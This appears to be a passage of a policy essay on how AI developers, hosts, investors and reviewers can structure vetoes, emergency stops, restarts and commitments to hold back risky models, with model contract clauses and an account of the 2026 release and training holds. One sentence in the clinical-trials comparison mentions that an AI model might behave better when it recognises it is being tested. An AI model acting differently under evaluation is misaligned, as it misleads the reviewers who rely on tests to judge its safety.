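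Whether a stable status quo is good depends on what the status quo is, which Tsebelis calls a tautology that people often ignore. Before release, the model is on guarded servers, and each extra veto makes it more likely to stay there. After release, the model is on sale, and if three parties must agree to withdraw it, any one of them can keep it available. A contract that required everyone's consent to "any change in availability" would therefore help prevent a hasty release but make it harder to withdraw a dangerous model.

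Some vetoes make no difference. Tsebelis calls a veto player "absorbed" if it would accept every change that the other veto players accept. An investor who wants to release every model the chief executive wants to release could hold a formal veto without ever changing a decision. A safety committee's veto may also have little effect if its members owe their jobs to the chief executive.

### How errors combine

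*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares organisations where one approval is enough with organisations where everyone must approve. Those that require everyone's approval accept fewer bad projects but reject more good ones.

The same arithmetic applies to AI models. In this example, three reviewers make independent errors. Each passes an unsafe model 20% of the time and blocks a safe one 10% of the time.

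| Rule for release | Unsafe models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Two of the three must approve | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Any one may approve | 48.8% | 0.1% |

If all three reviewers must approve, an unsafe model gets out only when all three make a mistake, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. But a safe model also needs all three approvals, and it gets them only 72.9% of the time. Under majority rule, an unsafe model gets out if exactly two reviewers are wrong (9.6%) or all three are (0.8%), for a total of 10.4%.

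The last row also applies if all three reviewers must agree to withdraw a model already on sale. All three recognise an unsafe model in only 51.2% of cases, so it stays available in the other 48.8%. The same reviewers would have stopped all but 0.8% of unsafe models before launch, with the same skill.

Majority rule and unanimity give different results only when exactly two of the three reviewers approve. If one model in 20 is unsafe, as in the earlier example of a regulator, about 2% of the models with two approvals and one objection are unsafe. In that example, a hold was worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeded 10%, so the developer should release these models, and majority rule is better. If the public's losses from a disaster were ten times as large, the cut-off would fall to 1% and unanimity would be better. Sah and Stiglitz apply a similar test to two reviewers. Requiring both to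 approve is worthwhile only if the projects they disagree on are, on average, worth rejecting.

### Three readers of one report

The 0.8% figure depends heavily on the reviewers making independent mistakes. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) explains how shared evidence undermines that independence. An observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and sees ten jurors vote to acquit should suspect that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too. Adding jurors helps the jury interpret the evidence correctly, but the chance of a correct majority verdict can't rise above the chance that the evidence points to the truth. Dietrich's *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* gives the example of economic advisers in 2007 who all saw the same apparently safe bank balance sheets.

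Reviewers who all rely on the developer's safety report have the same problem. Suppose the report makes 15% of unsafe models look safe, and every reviewer passes those models. Each reviewer's own mistakes on the other unsafe models bring her error rate to 20%, as before. If all three must approve, they release about 15% of unsafe models instead of 0.8%, and even thirty reviewers could not get the rate below 15%.

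The veto holders could still block 27.1% of safe models if their mistaken objections come from individual misreadings. The developer would then face all the launch delays of a unanimity rule but get little of its protection.

Replacing one reader with someone who runs her own tests greatly reduces the share of unsafe models released. If her 20% error rate is independent of the report, the three reviewers together release only about 3% of unsafe models. An agreement should therefore specify where each reviewer's evidence comes from before it adds more reviewers.

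### What the agreement must settle

Whoever can make proposals has an advantage, because the others can only accept or refuse them. Tsebelis shows that a party making a take-it-or-leave-it offer can choose its favourite among all the options the others would accept. If managers offer a safety committee a choice between launching Heron on 1 March with one extra classifier and cancelling it, the committee might choose the launch even if it would have preferred a three-week delay. Letting the committee propose conditions or a later date solves this.

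Only a few parties should have a veto, since each one adds wrongful holds. Other parties can still have a right to submit evidence.

The rules need to define what a reviewer's silence means, or a reviewer can block a model by doing nothing. Tsebelis gives the example of legislatures that require a majority of all members, where an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If a third of the members are away, three quarters of those present must vote in favour, and if half are away, the vote must be unanimous. If silence counts as consent, an overworked reviewer can let a model through by not responding. A deadline with a named deputy reduces both problems.

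The agreement should list the evidence that each reviewer receives and count the reviewer's deadline from the day all of it arrives. Appeals need a deadline too, and the agreement must specify whether a hold continues during an appeal. If the hold lapses, the developer can launch the model before the appeal is decided.

### Stopping alone and restarting together

If any one of four parties can stop a model alone, a stop can take minutes instead of the days all four may need to arrange a meeting. But this rule also produces more false alarms. If each party has an independent 5% chance per year of mistakenly stopping a safe model, the chance of at least one mistaken stop in a year is 18.5%. That risk is tolerable if a mistaken stop lasts a day.

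Requiring all four parties to agree to a restart can make a pause last much longer. The delay is modest if the reviewers are honest. If each independently has a 90% chance of recognising a repaired model in a weekly vote, all four will do so 65.6% of the time, and a restart will take about one and a half votes on average. But a party that benefits from the delay can keep refusing, and any party can demand something in return for its consent, such as a discount.

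It seems better to let one party stop the model briefly but require someone else to confirm the danger for the stop to continue. A reviewer who can check the repair should approve the restart. The party that called the stop shouldn't be able to veto the restart, because it may be reluctant to admit a mistake. The developer shouldn't decide alone either, although OpenAI did so after its 2026 holds.

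A stop that expires automatically is hard to abuse, but a dangerous model could return to the market if testing runs late. The agreement can reduce that risk by restoring only the abilities that nobody disputes.

### Bad faith, deadlock and carelessness

A host with a competing model could object to every launch and would rarely need to invent a reason, because every frontier model has some flaw. Requiring objectors to submit evidence and say what would satisfy them makes it harder to block launches this way. A stronger protection is to let the host submit evidence, as Amazon did with Fable 5, but leave the decision to someone without a competing product.

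If the rules fix what happens in a deadlock, whoever prefers that outcome has no reason to compromise. Managers can keep arguing until the deadline if unresolved disputes end in release, and objectors can do the same if they end in a hold. The parties should therefore agree, before any dispute arises, on a tie-breaker who has no stake in the result.

Sharing a decision can also make each reviewer less careful. *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees*, based on interviews with people who oversee medical trials, quotes a statistician who said that investigators, the steering committee and the sponsor share the responsibility. If three reviewers each rely on the others and miss 60% of unsafe models instead of 20%, together they will pass 21.6% of them even if all three must approve, slightly more than the 20% that one careful reviewer would pass.

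Even a careful reviewer can talk herself out of an objection. If all three reviewers must approve, her refusal changes the result only when the other two approve. In the earlier example, two independent approvals and her own objection left a 2% chance that the model was unsafe, so she might reasonably decide to approve it. But if the other two only read the developer's report, or set aside their own objections by the same reasoning, their approvals are much weaker evidence that the model is safe. Under the agreement, each reviewer should record what she found before she sees the others' verdicts, and leave it to the decision rule to combine the findings.

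### How clinical trials stop and restart

Medical researchers have used independent monitoring committees since the 1960s. The US Food and Drug Administration describes their work in a draft guide, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). A trial's sponsor, the company or institution running it, appoints outside experts to review the results as they arrive. These experts are often the only people who can see which patients received the treatment. They advise the sponsor whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

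A clinical trial's sponsor can usually reject the advice of its data monitoring committee. In *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials*, Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) examined 13 committees' charters and found that every committee was advisory. Only three charters gave the sponsor or trial leaders a deadline to respond, and only two covered disagreements between them and the committee. One of the two provided for an outside arbitrator. The other let the committee disband but barred its members from announcing what they had recommended. The sample was small and not random because the researchers had trouble obtaining charters.

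Some trials have firmer rules. The protocol for a bowel cancer trial, *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, set numerical criteria for stopping after the first 80 patients, such as fewer than half of the experimental group completing the planned surgery. The steering committee made the final decision, but it had to tell the ethics committee whenever it didn't follow the monitors' advice. AI developers could easily copy this rule by requiring managers to tell the board each time they overrule a safety reviewer.

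The FDA itself has a real veto, called a clinical hold. For biological products, FDA procedure lets a trial begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless it imposes a hold, so silence means consent. Once there is a hold, silence means the opposite. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* sets out the steps:

- The FDA tries to resolve the problem with the sponsor first, unless patients face immediate and serious risk.
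- The director of the division reviewing the drug, or someone acting for the director, orders the hold, by telephone if necessary.
- The FDA sends written reasons within 30 days.
- The sponsor answers every problem in the letter, and the FDA reviews a complete answer within 30 days.
- The trial restarts only after the FDA notifies the sponsor that it may.

A sponsor can ask the FDA to reconsider a hold, but the hold stays in force in the meantime. The FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* records an objection that a hold should take effect only after the sponsor has used up its appeals, unless patients' safety or rights are at stake. The FDA replied that its procedures had to suit reviewers with little time to decide.

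This division of labour would suit AI models well, since one official can stop a trial quickly and the sponsor can't restart it alone. Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Trial monitors can compare treated patients with untreated ones, while reviewers of AI models have to judge the risk of rare disasters that may never occur in a test. An AI model might also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, which a drug can't do. Trial monitors may know more than the sponsor about the interim results, whereas an AI developer usually sees the evidence first and decides how much to share. The FDA's rules also apply to competing drug companies, while a private agreement binds only the parties that sign it.

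### Model clauses for one release

Heron's developer wants to launch on 1 March. Its host has found a jailbreak and wants a delay, but also sells a rival model. An investor owes the developer an instalment when Heron launches and opposes any delay. A hospital group, the largest customer, wants Heron soon but can't afford to lose it once doctors depend on it. They could have signed these terms in advance:

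1. **Proposal.** The developer proposes a release by giving its safety committee and an outside assessor the full safety case, test results and written dissents. The other parties receive a summary. The committee and the assessor may propose conditions or a later date.
2. **Consent.** Release requires written consent from both the committee and the assessor. The host, investor and customer may submit safety evidence. The host may decline to offer the model and the customer may decline to use it, but neither may block its release elsewhere.
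3. **Evidence.** The assessor tests the model before reading the developer's conclusions. All four parties share the assessor's fee. Every objection must describe a danger and what would resolve it.
4. **Silence.** The committee and the assessor answer within 21 days of receiving complete evidence. If either misses the deadline, a named deputy has five more days. After that, silence counts as refusal, and any party may appeal.
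5. **Emergency stop.** The developer, host or assessor may suspend a released model everywhere for 72 hours on evidence of serious harm. Nobody may do this twice on the same evidence.
6. **Extension.** The suspension continues if the assessor finds the danger credible. If the assessor needs more time, undisputed abilities return and the rest stay off for up to seven more days.
7. **Restart.** If the assessor extends a suspension, the model returns when the assessor confirms the repair and the committee approves. The party that called the stop may comment but may not refuse.
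8. **Appeal and ties.** An arbitrator whom all four parties chose in advance settles appeals and disagreements between the committee and the assessor within five days. Any hold continues meanwhile. If the arbitrator misses the deadline, a named substitute decides within another five days.
9. **Money.** A hold under these terms moves the investor's payment date back by the same number of days. It doesn't breach the customer's contract if the developer supplies the agreed fallback model.

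Under these terms, the host would give its jailbreak to the assessor, who would try to reproduce it. If it worked, the assessor might consent to launching Heron on 1 March with its cyber abilities switched off, or ask for three more weeks, in which case the investor would pay three weeks later. The hospital group would have a tested fallback if someone suspended Heron after launch.

The second clause still leaves the host an effective veto if no other company has enough chips to run Heron. The developer would need a separate promise of computing capacity, which the host could refuse only on safety grounds.

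## Whether a hold survives commercial pressure

Heron's developer and its partners could easily sign those clauses while the model was still in training. By 1 March the developer has paid for the training, customers are waiting, and a rival may be about to launch, so the clauses are much harder to honor than they were to sign.

### Why early promises are hard to keep

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained how a sincere plan can fail. A government wants to keep people from building on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is better than letting them flood. Builders expect this, so they build anyway and the government pays for the dams.

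A developer may promise to hold any dangerous model, but if investors and customers expect it to release a finished model anyway, they will plan around the launch date. Those plans make it harder for the developer to wait.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling proposed keeping a commitment by making it impossible or harmful to back down. He noted that textbooks list being sued among the legal privileges of a corporation. Nobody would lend to a company they couldn't sue, so this privilege lets a company make promises that others can rely on. Frontier developers mostly can't make such promises about safety. A developer writes its own safety policy and can usually rewrite it, and the people who would be endangered by a broken hold have no contract to enforce.

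A hold lasts if breaking it would cost the developer at least as much as it would gain:

*F* + *qP* ≥ *G*.

Here *G* is the developer's gain from breaking the hold, and *F* is the harm it should expect to bear itself, such as damages, repairs and lost trust. The chance that someone punishes the breach is *q*, and *P* is the penalty.

Suppose launching Heron now is worth $1.2 billion more than waiting, the developer expects to bear $0.3 billion of harm, and *q* is 60%. The penalty must then be at least ($1.2 billion − $0.3 billion) ÷ 0.6, or $1.5 billion. A penalty equal to the whole gain would be too small, because the developer has a 40% chance of avoiding it. Harm to the public enters this calculation only to the extent that courts, customers or staff make the developer bear it.

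If a rival releases a similar model first, Heron's developer loses customers while it waits. That raises the gain from breaking the hold to, say, $1.8 billion, so the penalty must rise to $2.5 billion. The gain could fall instead, since the developer can no longer be first, but customers in this market seem to move quickly to new models. The pressure to break the hold is therefore greatest when waiting does little to limit what the public is exposed to, which is why several developers take rivals into account in their policies.

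### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. By version 2.2 of its policy, in May 2025, Anthropic had added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer created a serious risk by passing a threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3, effective 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

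Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 frameworks that its adoption of the protocols they described might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. OpenAI's competitor clause is narrower, because OpenAI must still keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

In the model above, a competitor clause sets *q* to zero just as *G* rises. Nobody can punish the developer for a step its own policy allows, so no penalty, however large, will make it hold the AI system back. OpenAI's conditions reduce this problem by keeping some protection in place. A clause that depends only on who is ahead ends the obligation altogether, and the developer usually judges for itself who is ahead.

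Stelling and colleagues warned that such clauses could lower standards across the industry. If each of three developers may relax when another does, one careless release can free all three from their promises, and each can truthfully say that it only followed the others. The clauses can also make a promise empty from the start. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, by a software blogger, had described an earlier Anthropic offer to slow down if every rival did as one the company would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse.

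The developers reply that pausing alone may let a less careful developer take the lead. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrated this with rough numbers. If advanced AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when the careful company builds it quickly, and a 60% chance when someone else builds it, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

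The arithmetic is right, but every developer can use it to justify continuing. Suppose two companies each put their own chance of success at 80% and the other's at 60%. Both will keep going, although they can't both be the more careful one. If slowing down together would raise the chance of success to 90%, both would prefer that to racing, yet neither would stop first. The argument is therefore a good reason to seek an agreement, but a weaker reason for a company to remove a pause from its own policy. A developer could keep a short unconditional hold, long enough to finish its safeguards, and make only longer holds conditional.

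### The holds of 2026

Anthropic's conduct after February doesn't match its weaker promise very closely. In November it delayed training its next model, even though it says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The next table compares that delay with the year's other main holds. The judgements about rivals are approximate.

| Hold | Who called it | Who bore the cost | How long it lasted | Were rivals ahead? | What ended it |
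|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Claude Mythos | Anthropic | Anthropic | February to June | No, by Anthropic's account | Classifiers that Anthropic judged strong enough |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | Anthropic and its customers | Nearly 19 days for Fable 5 | Probably not | The government lifted its order after Anthropic built a new classifier |
| General release of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, at the government's request | OpenAI and waiting customers | 13 days | Anthropic's best models were offline for the first few days | OpenAI released it after consulting officials |
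| RL on OpenAI's latest models | OpenAI | OpenAI | Two weeks | Roughly level | Stronger monitoring and environments |
| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | OpenAI | OpenAI | Until 28 August, with no public start date | Roughly level | Requirements that OpenAI set |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Anthropic | Anthropic | Several weeks | Roughly level | Unclear |
| Training and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | OpenAI | Probably at least six days, to 1 October | Roughly level; Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 5.5 | Repairs and OpenAI's own red-teaming |
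| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI and waiting customers | Permanent for that version | Roughly level | Nothing |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | Anthropic | At least six weeks, November to January | Roughly level; Google was releasing new models | Still in force in early December |
| General release of some newer Claude models | Anthropic | Anthropic and waiting customers | No end date | Roughly level; Google was releasing new models | Still in force in early December |

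The longest completed hold, on Mythos, happened when the developer thought it was ahead. That fits the model, because customers who can't find anything better elsewhere will wait. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that holding Mythos back had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But the hold was only partial, since selected partners paid to use Mythos from April.

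No developer is known to have kept a self-imposed hold for months while a rival took its customers. Anthropic's pretraining delay could become the first real test. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the announcement, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and claimed first place on a coding index for the last of them. If Google is still gaining in January and Anthropic's security work isn't finished, Anthropic will have to choose between finishing that work and keeping up with Google.

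### What a voluntary hold can show

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its latest model to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident had caused the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January.

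Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could verify the delay, since outsiders had not seen the original November date and will not see training start, and Anthropic decides when the work is good enough. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway, in which case the delay would barely slow its work.

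The one piece of better evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, in which it had already told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month. Securities law penalises false statements in a prospectus, so inventing the delay would have been a serious risk. Anthropic therefore probably moved a date it had actually planned, although the filing can't show how much progress the company gave up.

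Lifland (2026) tried to estimate that progress in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. His group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI development and wants a much longer slowdown. It estimates from its model that the pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If a 42-day delay sets those capabilities back by two or three days, the earlier formula for displaced work, *t*(1 − *r*), implies that the other work makes about 93% to 95% of the progress Anthropic would otherwise have made.

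Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. He and Lifland could both be right, since a developer can lose its place in the market without the field slowing down much. But if the hold has barely slowed Anthropic's progress, keeping it is weak evidence of what the company would do if a hold set it back seriously.

The rise in Anthropic's share price on the day of the announcement doesn't show whether investors punish caution. The shares closed 15.9% higher, but attentive investors already knew about the delay, and Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares by that day's close because MSCI was adding them to its indexes.

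Public records also leave out failures. Suppose developers start 20 holds in a year, quietly abandon 12 under pressure and announce the other eight. Outsiders would see eight holds, all of them kept, when the real success rate was 40%. OpenAI's two-week pause became public only when it was apparently over, so if it had collapsed after three days, outsiders might never have heard of it. To measure how often holds survive, someone outside the company would need to be told about every hold when it begins.

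The holds of 2026 do show that developers can stop valuable work without going bankrupt or losing their staff. Some of the pressure inside these companies now favours caution, too. An Axios article, reposted by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026), reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. If key researchers would resign over a broken hold, *F* is larger than it appears from a developer's accounts.

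### Making a hold expensive to break

The devices below work on different parts of the condition. The figures start from the same illustration, with no rival release.

| Device | What it changes | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $1.5 billion |
| Contracts that move deadlines during a hold | *G* falls from $1.2 billion to $0.6 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Outside verification | *q* rises from 60% to 90% | $1.0 billion |
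| Insurance that pays even after a breach | *F* falls from $0.3 billion to $0.15 billion | $1.75 billion |

Excusing missed milestones seems to be the most efficient option. An investor that moves its payment date back, or a customer that accepts a fallback model, removes part of the temptation to break a hold without catching or punishing anyone. But contracts can't remove the gain from taking a rival's customers, so some penalty is still necessary.

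Most existing fines are too small to deter a developer from breaking a hold. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would hardly affect a decision worth $1.2 billion. The European Union's maximum, about $2 billion for a company of Anthropic's size, would be enough in this example if the developer expected at least a 45% chance of having to pay it. But that fine applies to breaches of the AI Act, and a developer can break a voluntary hold without breaching the Act.

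A deposit would avoid a long court case. The developer could place $1 billion with a neutral trustee and lose it if it launched before an outside assessor confirmed that the safeguards were ready. If the developer had a 90% chance of forfeiting the money, the deposit would be just large enough to deter an early launch. At 5% interest, tying up the money for three months would cost about $12.5 million. The forfeited money shouldn't go to the assessor or to a competitor, which would then have a reason to invent breaches. Anthropic and OpenAI could afford this deposit, but a small developer might need a bank to guarantee it.

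Insurance can strengthen or weaken a hold. If the insurer pays for harm even after the developer breaks its hold, breaking it costs the developer less. If the policy lapses on an early release, the developer bears the loss. An insurer that charges less for stronger safeguards also gives the developer another reason to finish them. Insurers would struggle to set premiums, though, because they have almost no accident records. Legal liability has a similar effect on *F*. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees with Amodei that complying with a new AI law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Such protection would weaken holds by shifting the cost of harm from the developer to its victims.

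Verification raises *q*, the chance of discovery, but it needs a penalty behind it. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. In the model, even a 100% chance of discovery adds nothing if the penalty, *P*, is zero. This is slightly overstated, because exposure can drive away customers and staff. Even so, access for evaluators, which thezvi thinks neither company has fully delivered, is only half of the remedy.

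Schelling also suggested removing the option of breaking a promise, which software can sometimes do. Under an experimental rule, Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Tech Trenches doubts the rule because Anthropic decides which work counts as safety, and compares the rule to written instructions that a coding agent ignored. Anthropic could block the model from capability research automatically, much as OpenAI's Control Room blocks unapproved jobs. Managers could still change the settings, but the change would leave a record for an evaluator to find.

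The waiting period may also matter more than the widely reported delay. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the waiting period throughout the rapid progress he expects, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. These median forecasts are uncertain, but they suggest that a recurring limit on how developers use a model can slow progress more than a single pause that lets other research continue.

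### Slowing down together

If every developer held at once, none would lose customers to the others. In the earlier example, an agreement that kept the rival from releasing would lower the gain from breaking the hold from $1.8 billion to $1.2 billion, and the necessary penalty from $2.5 billion to $1.5 billion. Enforcement would still be necessary, because each company could profit by being the only one to launch.

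In July 2026, senior employees at several leading developers called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development and acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Their statement appears to be the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. It is evidence that people inside the companies feel the commitment problem, but it did not bind their employers.

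On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Developers would accept embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek terms with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training. Anthropic committed only to the first step. He wrote that the second needed government support because some forms of coordination were "legally challenging".

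The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the companies began their discussions before the essay appeared. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) says the model is FINRA, the private regulator that oversees American brokers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned body had a name by 28 September. It doesn't appear to have started work by early December.

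FINRA is an imperfect model for a voluntary body of AI developers, because American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. Unless Congress made membership compulsory, a developer that disliked a ruling from the AI body could leave, and the developers most likely to leave would be the ones the others were worried about.

Competition law limits what these companies may agree on. Sharing details of a new attack or a flaw in a model is fairly safe, because in a 2014 statement American antitrust agencies accepted similar exchanges about cyber threats. Agreements about release dates, training investment or the pace of development are riskier because they can restrict output, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Each company may slow its own models for safety, but a joint slowdown by competitors could be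 illegal even if they all believe it is necessary.

The companies have sought protection from this risk. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a much broader request to Congress and regulators for an exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. But the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI could begin without waiting for an exemption.

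Officials were sceptical of the request for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", or protecting the leaders from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law already allowed cooperation on safety and invited the laboratories to bring him specific concerns. Hanley and Rao went further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) and called the request a ruse.

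The department was reportedly considering new guidance, and a company can also ask it to review a proposed agreement in advance. Either would help with narrow projects such as joint testing. But guidance binds only the agency that issues it, so private plaintiffs can still sue. On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, alleging an illegal pact to slow down. Their main evidence was that the other companies' leaders had publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. Huamani reports that the subscribers accept each company's right to slow down alone and object only to companies slowing down together.

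Public agreement with an essay seems weak evidence of a binding deal, especially since the companies kept releasing models. The antitrust suit can still discourage cooperation, because successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses under American law. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on it.

Legislation has also moved slowly. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a July bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would exempt the sharing of threat information, the part of cooperation that already carries the least legal risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) records a continuing debate among its contributors in mid-November over whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. Axios counted no new federal laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

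Amodei's second essay relies more on legislation. He wants Congress to require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model can help improve future ones, and to let the government block training or release (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*; Lifland). A law would reduce the antitrust problem because companies wouldn't have to make a deal with each other. It would also bind developers that refused to join an agreement. Sacks, the president's technology adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories could more easily afford the fixed costs than small ones. Limiting the waiting period to the most capable models would answer much of that objection.

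A domestic law would not bind foreign developers. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a single 90-day delay would use up a quarter to half of a lead that size. Repeated delays could use up the rest, unless China slowed down too or export controls held its developers back. Lifland concludes that only an international agreement could provide the years he thinks are necessary, and he would have the United States pause AI research first to show China that it was serious. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.
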